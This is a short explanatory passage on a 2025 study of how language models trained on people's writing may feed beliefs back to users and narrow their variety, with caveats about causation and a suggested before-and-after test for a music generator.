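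*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) studies a feedback loop in which language models learn people's beliefs from their writing, repeat those beliefs to users, and then learn again from what users write next. The researchers suspected that this loop would reduce the variety of beliefs and could entrench false ones. They built a mathematical model, ran simulations with language models, and looked at records of how people used OpenAI's GPT models. The variety in those records dropped suddenly after new versions came out, and the drop lasted.

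That pattern fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because a new version may also attract different users or encourage different tasks, and either could change the variety of what people write. The study also concerned ideas in conversation, and its results may not apply to taste in songs or pictures. A music service could look for the same pattern by measuring how varied its listeners' requests are before and after each new version of its generator, and making the same comparison for held-out users. A drop among only the exposed listeners would show that the generator was narrowing what people ask for, even if each of them was happy with the result.
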